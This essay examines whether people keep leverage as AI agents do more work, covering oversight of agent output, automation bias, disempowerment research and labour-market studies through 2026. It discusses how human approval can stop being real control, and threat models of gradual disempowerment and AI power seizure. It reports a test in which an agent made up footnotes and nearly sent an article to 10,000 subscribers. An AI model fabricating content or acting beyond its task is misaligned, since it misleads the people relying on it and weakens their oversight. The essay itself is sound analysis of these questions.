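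The remaining human work has also shifted toward deciding. Inc. Russia reports that employees said the strategic part of their jobs had grown from a fifth of their time to 90%. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). Some of the increase comes from the company's growth, but meeting time also rose 16% among technical staff who manage nobody.

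### More output than anyone can read

These people may be deciding based on work they haven't read. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long an employee would need to read everything her agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department.

| Department | Reading time for a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
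| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

Reading it would take non-technical staff as a whole about half the working week. For an engineer, 424 hours of reading is more than six million words a week, or roughly 60 novels.

Managers don't read everything their staff write, and engineers can run automatic tests on code they have never looked at. An engineer could also read a random sample. Reading for four hours a week would cover just under 1% of her agents' output, enough to notice a mistake they make all the time. But she would miss a single harmful change about 99 times out of 100, so catching it would depend on a test or another reviewer. Quality has not obviously declined so far. Diario TI reports that agents' code did no worse than people's on several measures of how much of it later needed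 correcting or deleting, though such measures can miss serious faults.

Employees have responded by building tools to track their agents. This "meta-work", which also includes writing instructions for agents and checking their results, grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. In the infrastructure group it reached 29%. Some employees write performance reviews of their agents, and some have an agent sort other agents' requests or check their output.

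The growth of meta-work shows that people are still trying to steer the work, and that doing so takes more effort than it did. Using AI to check AI could save a lot of that effort, but an engineer who relies on a checking agent has to trust the checker instead, and two agents built on the same model may well overlook the same mistake.

### What happened at 58 other firms

For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude, including dental practices, law firms, hedge funds and a trucking company. They held 66 interviews and collected nearly 300 examples of AI use, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. Most of the benefits came from producing more, and the most valuable uses nearly always required a firm to change its processes or people's roles. Of 100 internal tools that interviewees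 had built with AI and described in detail, 80 automated work that people used to do by hand.

Only two firms said AI had eliminated a role and cost someone a job. About two-thirds said they had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs* gives 11% for reduced hiring, perhaps because that is a share of the 300 examples and not of the firms.

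One firm tried to double the output of its expert reviewers by automating part of the approval process. The reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards to cooperate. TechRadar reports that such resistance can lead firms to abandon an automated process or leave them with a fragile one. The reviewers had leverage because the firm needed their knowledge to set up the system. Other employees had less, since five of the 58 firms had pushed out staff who refused to use AI.

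When AI began writing the first drafts of some documents at one law firm, junior lawyers lost the practice that had taught them to judge a draft. The firm now has junior and senior lawyers correct AI's drafts together, according to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*. That seems a sensible way to make sure somebody can still review the drafts in ten years, but it uses up some of the time AI saves.

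Both studies come from Anthropic, which sells AI and would like its customers to believe that AI makes staff more productive without eliminating their jobs. The interviews also left out firms that had tried Claude and stopped using it. Two of the four people who wrote the workforce study work elsewhere, one at MIT and one at the software company Atlassian, but the study uses Anthropic's records and covers Anthropic's own workplace.

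There is less independent evidence about firms. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning find that start-ups built around AI employ about 25% fewer people than comparable ones. So even firms that could design every job around AI from the start still employ about three-quarters as many people as their peers, though they may produce more with them.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, reports in One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap* that executives tell him a few teams of two or three people now finish projects that used to take dozens of people months. They say this causes bitter disputes with legal, marketing and sales departments. His account rests on conversations, but it suggests that when a firm uses AI heavily, its speed can be limited by how fast its people agree with one another.

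### When approval amounts to control

Someone who approves an AI's proposals controls them only if she has time to examine them, knows enough to recognise a bad one, and is free to reject it even when that delays everyone.

A loan officer's approval rate can't show whether she controls the decisions an AI system recommends. Suppose she reviews 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, and catches 80 of the mistakes. The lender then installs a better model that makes only ten mistakes. She now finds so few that she stops reading closely, and she catches only one.

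| | Earlier model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 10 |
| Mistakes the officer catches | 80 | 1 |
| Mistakes that get through | 20 | 9 |
| Recommendations she accepts | 92% | 99.9% |

Davidson would point out that the lender has a good reason to prefer the second arrangement, because it gives borrowers better decisions. But the officer now has almost no influence on the outcome, and she would probably miss it if the model began to favour the wrong borrowers. Nobody could tell this from her records, because a perfectly careful officer would also have accepted 99% of the recommendations.

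The lender could find out by planting some recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many she rejects. Airports test baggage screeners the same way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. A firm that wants to prove its people are in control should publish the share of planted errors they catch, which would be much more informative than the number of decisions they sign.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to go along with a machine. A professor of information systems at Drexel University warns that it can develop from good experience with a system, according to Inc. Russia. After months of reliable service, employees learn that checking hardly ever changes the result, yet their employer still expects them to step in when the system fails and to take responsibility for the mistake.

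New users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, according to usage records reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among people who have used it for around 750 sessions, the rate is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean they are more careless.

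Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, which seems plausible. Someone who knows the tool well may prefer to watch it and step in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each action beforehand. But an interruption shows only that someone was paying attention. Experienced users may also give Claude harder jobs, which would need more interruptions even if those users were watching less closely.

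### Approving things one doesn't believe

People can also approve work that doesn't reflect their own views. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai. It calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

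In one of their examples, a woman wants to save a forest from a development that would clear it. She is short of time, so she asks AI to write her comment to the planning authority. If the comment misstates her position and she sends it anyway, the authority doesn't learn what she thinks, even though she approved every word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and health. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, which Sharma and colleagues treat as making disempowerment more likely.

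These are mostly rates of potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. But in a few cases, users came back to say they regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, because the words weren't really theirs.

Moderate and severe cases seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The trend comes from conversations on which users left feedback, so a change in who leaves feedback could explain it. In the same data, users gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on customer satisfaction to detect the problem would be misled.

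The sample consists of consumer chats, so it can't show how often office workers approve things they don't agree with. Sharma and colleagues do explain how the problem could spread to the economy. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win on speed while their work drifts away from what their human members value, a growing share of the economy's output could stop reflecting human values even though a person is still nominally in charge of each piece. Duvenaud and Douglas, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

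They don't regard every lost skill as a loss of power. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where she wants. That is true while the GPS works, but people who worry about dependence are mainly concerned with what happens when it fails.

### How the four views fare

People who think leverage fades early would expect competition to push firms to hand over judgement as well as tasks, and staff to lose influence while they still have plenty of work. That pressure exists at Anthropic, where an employee quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. But the predicted loss of influence doesn't fit the company's experienced staff, whom it seems to need as much as ever even though agents log 86% of the hours. It may fit junior staff better, since they make up a shrinking share of the company's technical hires.

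On the bottleneck view, whatever people still do becomes scarcer and more valuable as agents multiply. This view fits the evidence best. Anthropic is hiring for judgement, AI coding tools increase commits far more than releases, and a handful of reviewers could delay a firm's plans. The view also implies that the leverage belongs to people whose judgement is hard to replace, and they may be a small part of the workforce.

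If ownership and law matter most, a firm's owners and managers should keep their authority however many hours AI agents work. Between March and August, agent hours at Anthropic went from slightly more than human hours to at least six times as many, and there is no sign that the company's owners and managers lost authority. This fits the ownership view but is only weak evidence for it, because the company would look the same from outside if its managers had started to approve whatever Claude proposed.

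The dependence view predicts that people's ability to check AI's work will fall behind, and that they will find it harder and harder to take the work back. The evidence bears mainly on the first prediction. An engineer with 424 hours of reading a week clearly cannot check it all herself, although tests and sampling make up for some of that. Neither agent hours nor waiting times can test the second prediction, but Anthropic could test it with a drill like the grid operator's, by having one department work without Claude for a week.

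## Whether a loss of leverage would show in time to act

People would have to notice a loss of leverage in figures on jobs, income and politics while they still had enough influence to reverse it. They would have to rely on such figures because a country can't switch AI off for a week, as a firm can, to find out how well it manages without it.

### Responding as it happens

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that work on a gradual loss of leverage can probably wait, because people can deal with the problem as it emerges. The loss would take years, so researchers would come to understand it much better than they can today, and they could use more capable AI to help. If it went far enough to hurt everyone, everyone would have a strong reason to fix it. Early work is urgent on the risk that AI systems or a small group of people will seize power, because that danger might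 become obvious only when it was too late, and whoever was behind it would fight any attempt to stop them.

Kulveit and colleagues think the institutions that would have to correct a loss of leverage are under the same pressure as the economy. Governments normally restrain companies, and public opinion restrains governments, but companies also influence governments and the public. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape government policy and attitudes to smoking. AI companies with a much larger share of the economy could try the same.

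Fixing one institution can also weaken another. If a government regulates what people see to protect them from manipulative AI content, it gains more power over what they know about the government itself. Giving voters more direct control would help limit that power, but it would also leave policy more exposed to whatever the content had persuaded voters to want. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies will try harder to get round a restriction the more money it costs, and that a country which accepts the cost alone may fall behind countries that don't.

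Even so, they believe people can still intervene. Both sides therefore accept that people have leverage now, but disagree about whether it would last long enough for people to notice a problem and agree on a response. That depends partly on which signs come first.

### Junior hiring at Anthropic

Junior hiring should be one of the first things to change, because a firm can cut it without dismissing anyone. At Anthropic, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires and, since early 2025, from 21% to 14% of technical staff, according to Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*.

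But the company was growing very fast, and the number of technical hires rose. If a firm hires 27 juniors among 100 technical staff one year and 27 among 300 the next, their share of hires falls from 27% to 9% even though the firm hired just as many. So the percentages alone don't show that Anthropic hired fewer juniors. A survey of managers from April 2026 gives more direct evidence of AI's effect. Roughly one in three managers in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said AI had led them to hire fewer people, NDTV reports.

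Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's report. Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market soon, and investors would like to hear that its agents can do junior engineers' work. A single AI company is also a poor guide to other companies.

### The Stanford payroll study

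The largest American study of the question, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from the payroll company ADP. It compares employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI within each age group. In the August 2026 revision, which covers millions of workers up to June, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

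The 19% is the gap between young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI and their employment in other jobs. According to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*, young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of jobs and rose by 10% in the rest. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there are now 89 in the first and 110 in the second, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the 19% doesn't mean that AI has taken a fifth of young people's jobs.

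The gap on the same measure was 15% in July 2025, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu, so it has widened by four percentage points in 11 months. The 2025 paper's headline figure of 16% came from a different calculation, which allowed for changes at each employer.

Most of the gap arose because firms hired fewer young people. Little of it arose because more of them left or lost their jobs. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace tasks. Where AI mainly helps people do their work, employment was flat or rising. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause. The gap also remains after leaving out technology firms and computer occupations, or allowing for interest rates and remote work.

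Other results fit that explanation less well. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. It is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Huxiu adds that in the new version, the results depend more on the details of the method once the researchers allow for each firm's overall hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early descriptive indicators and don't present them as estimates of what AI caused.

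### Why unemployment hasn't risen

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in the Current Population Survey, which the US government uses to measure unemployment. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree. In June, July and August 2026, recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to their rate, and that broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

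Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a hospital or a shop, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. She may earn less and learn less than she would have as a programmer, but the unemployment rate won't show it. In July, Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market, with unemployment at 4.2% in June, according to Fortune (2026). But four months earlier, he and a colleague had found tentative signs that hiring of young workers had slowed. IO+'s *AI's real labor impact* (2026) reports that the rate at which young workers started jobs in exposed occupations fell by roughly 14%.

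The national averages also hide changes among young workers because there are so few of them. According to the Taiwanese financial news site Anue, early-career workers make up only about 7% of the 4.6 million people in the data behind Stanford's monthly dashboard. In the year to April 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 4.2% in the most exposed occupations and by 1.7% in less exposed ones. Across all ages, it fell by 0.2% in the most exposed occupations and rose by 0.1% in less exposed ones, changes too small to look like a warning.

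### What happened at Danish firms

The Stanford study compares occupations, so it can't show whether the firms that hired fewer young people were the ones using AI. Danish records can show this. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) used them to track every wage paid, month by month, by firms that first reported using AI in 2023. Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and to employ more people in exposed occupations, so the study measured how far each firm's employment fell below its own earlier trend, then compared adopters with firms that hadn't adopted AI.

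| Group | Shortfall in employment at AI adopters |
|---|---|
| All adopters, after two years | 6% |
| All adopters, by late 2025 | 11% |
| Jobs exposed to AI | 25% |
| Other jobs | 7% |

The whole effect came from reduced hiring at firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, and wages did not change. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that the hiring slowdown was most evident among younger and more educated workers.

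This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between occupations, but firms chose when to adopt AI. Expecting a bad year might lead a manager both to buy AI tools and to stop hiring, and comparing the firm with its past wouldn't reveal that.

Earlier Danish research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no difference in employment between workplaces that adopted AI chatbots and those that didn't. Their records ended in 2024, when the gap that Bonin and colleagues measure would have been much smaller. The two studies also define adoption differently, so timing may not be the only reason their results differ.

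Total employment in Denmark has hardly changed. A governor of the central bank told reporters that people who would have joined firms that adopted AI seem to have found work elsewhere. Employment has fallen in the industries most exposed to AI, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that fall to firms adopting it.

AI doesn't reduce hiring everywhere. *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (Kishan, 2026) summarises a study by Chandar and Klein Teeselink of 154 million employment records from 41 countries. Over five years, senior employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 6.7% while junior employment fell by 3%. These firms added more jobs overall than firms that didn't use AI, which is the opposite of the Danish result. This may be because growing firms are more likely to adopt AI, which the Danish study partly allows for by comparing each firm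 with its own past. In both studies, the losses fell mainly on people who hadn't yet been hired.

The people these losses affect have little leverage because they are scattered and have no employer to bargain with. Anthropic has an early warning system for jobs at risk and moves employees into other roles, but Wilmers and colleagues admit, as quoted in Mint, that "employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with." Experienced staff may gain leverage for a while because fewer people are learning to replace them.

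### How much warning that gives

Signs of trouble have therefore appeared while nearly everyone who wants a job has one, which supports Davidson. But they took about three years to appear, since the Danish firms adopted AI in 2023 and the study came out in September 2026. Whether that delay matters depends on how fast AI takes over work.

Suppose AI does 3% of the economy's work on its own today. The table shows the share that a study using three-year-old data would report five years from now, at two rates of growth.

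| Speed | True share after five years | Share the study would report |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every three years | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Doubles every year | 96% | 12% |

At the slower speed, a government would have somewhat outdated information but plenty of time to update it. At the faster one, it would still be debating whether 12% was a problem after people had lost almost all their work. The share is unlikely to double so regularly, but the example shows that when evidence arrives this late, Davidson's argument works only if "gradual" means decades, or at least many years.

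Faster evidence is available. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their June figures in mid-August, and the dashboard comes out monthly. Establishing the cause takes longer. The researchers first reported the gap in August 2025 and still can't say how much of it is due to AI. A government that waits for proof may wait for years, but if it acts on the first sign, it will sometimes mistake the effect of a change in interest rates for the effect of AI.

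### The labour share as a warning

The labour share is the obvious figure to watch for a loss of economic leverage, and it is at a record low of 53.0%. *AI Needs to Help Young Workers* (Khurana, 2026), an opinion column, suggests that AI may be letting firms get more out of their existing staff without paying them more. The column gives no estimate of the size of this effect, but a rough one is possible.

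Workers say that generative AI saves them 2.1% of their hours. If firms used all of that time to raise output or cut their payroll, and raised nobody's hourly pay, the labour share would have been 2.1% higher without AI, at 54.1%. AI would then have lowered the share by 1.1 percentage points. The real effect of the time saved is probably smaller, since some workers will have kept the time for themselves or won higher pay.

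Factors other than AI move the labour share by similar amounts. In the second quarter of 2026, prices rose so much faster than labour costs that the share fell by about 0.7 percentage points, nearly two-thirds of the fall that the time savings could explain. The longer decline is also much larger than AI's likely part in it. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, labour's share fell by nine percentage points between 2000 and 2023, before most firms had used generative AI.

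AI could also have lowered the labour share in ways that time savings don't capture, such as by making workers afraid to ask for a raise or by generating large profits for chipmakers. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect. The share could therefore be at a record low whether AI has barely affected it or has lowered it by a few percentage points. A stable share wouldn't be reassuring either, because if the bottleneck models are right, it could stay high until shortly before it collapsed.

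### Whether AI's share of work could jump

Early signs in hiring would be much less useful if AI's share of work could jump within months. Anthropic puts theoretical exposure in computer and mathematical occupations at 94% and observed exposure at 33%, which leaves room for such a jump.

High scores on tests like GDPval suggest AI could already do much of the rest, but it has scored far lower on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. For GDPval, OpenAI's economists looked for the tasks that take up the most time in 44 occupations that contribute heavily to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned these into 1,320 test tasks and graded the answers, according to Tawil. By March 2026, the best model matched or beat professionals on 83% of a subset of the GDPval tasks, but the best system on the Remote Labor Index reached the human standard on only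 4.17% of projects.

The freelance projects take days instead of hours, but their length can't explain the whole gap. If AI had an 83% chance of matching a professional on each working day of a project, it would complete a three-day project 57% of the time, and its chance would fall to 4% only if the project lasted 17 days. The projects must also be harder in other ways, or graded more strictly.

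Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that researchers want tests they can run quickly and often, so they choose tasks with clear instructions and a definite end. Real jobs are full of tasks that have neither. Models had caught up with experts on GDPval by early 2026, but the economic effects were still muted.

A researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave agents three of the organisation's own tasks to see what the tests were missing. One was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over 40 settings. Claude Code quickly produced a working site, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing. Another was to copy a finished article into the newsletter's publishing software, which takes a person about two hours. ChatGPT's agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the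 button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

That was in February, and agents have improved a great deal since. The researcher expected even odds of success on all three tasks by early 2029 at the latest, but thought the job would last some years longer because other parts of it would become the bottleneck. For example, if AI learned to write good questions for a podcast, the hard part would become asking a good follow-up during the conversation. This makes a sudden loss of whole jobs less likely, although it doesn't show how many such bottlenecks are left.

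A single task can still go from human to automated very quickly. As long as an agent might invent a footnote, somebody has to check the whole article. Once the agent is reliable enough to leave alone, it saves that person nearly all of the two hours the task takes. A small improvement in the agent can therefore shift much of the work from people to AI.

Whether the whole economy would jump depends on how many firms reach that point together. Suppose each firm, when it switches, goes overnight from having AI do 5% of its work to having it do 50%. If a tenth of the economy switches each year, the national share rises by 4.5 points a year, and there is time to respond. If a new model or a change in the law leads all firms to switch in the same year, the share rises by 45 points. Census figures show the number of firms using AI growing steadily so far, but they don't show how much work each firm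 has handed over. Bot Mutiny reports that agents at Anthropic began to log more hours than employees in May 2026 and logged six times as many by August, so a firm that is ready can change very fast. Most firms are much less ready, and they would also need enough computing power to run all the agents at once.

### What voters have done so far

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments track economic figures and also how one kind of power turns into another, including AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation. If companies that profit from AI could reliably buy the laws they wanted, people could lose political leverage while the labour market still looked healthy.

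The US midterm elections in November 2026 were an early test of the AI industry's political influence. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that groups favouring stricter safety rules had done well.

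This is evidence against the idea that money from AI already decides elections. It also shows that politicians will take up a complaint about AI while the economic harm is still small and disputed, which is the kind of early response Davidson expects. Young people who haven't been hired can't strike, but they can vote, and young people are more worried about AI than older people. In a Pew survey that Khurana cites, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people over 50.

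The result is weaker evidence of how much voters care about AI. Transformer concluded that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so most of the Democrats' victory must have had other causes. A politician who wins for other reasons may not feel bound by what she said about chatbots.

Winning an election also doesn't guarantee a change in what companies do. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer thinks strong legislation has become much more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it. The new Congress doesn't take office until January 2027, so nobody yet knows whether voters' concern will produce a law that the largest AI companies oppose, or whether a government could enforce one.

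The election can't settle the deeper disagreement either, because Americans voted while firms still needed their work and the government still needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues predict that votes will count for less once those needs end. So laws passed in the next few years could matter, particularly if they give people shares in AI companies or rights that a later government would find hard to take away.
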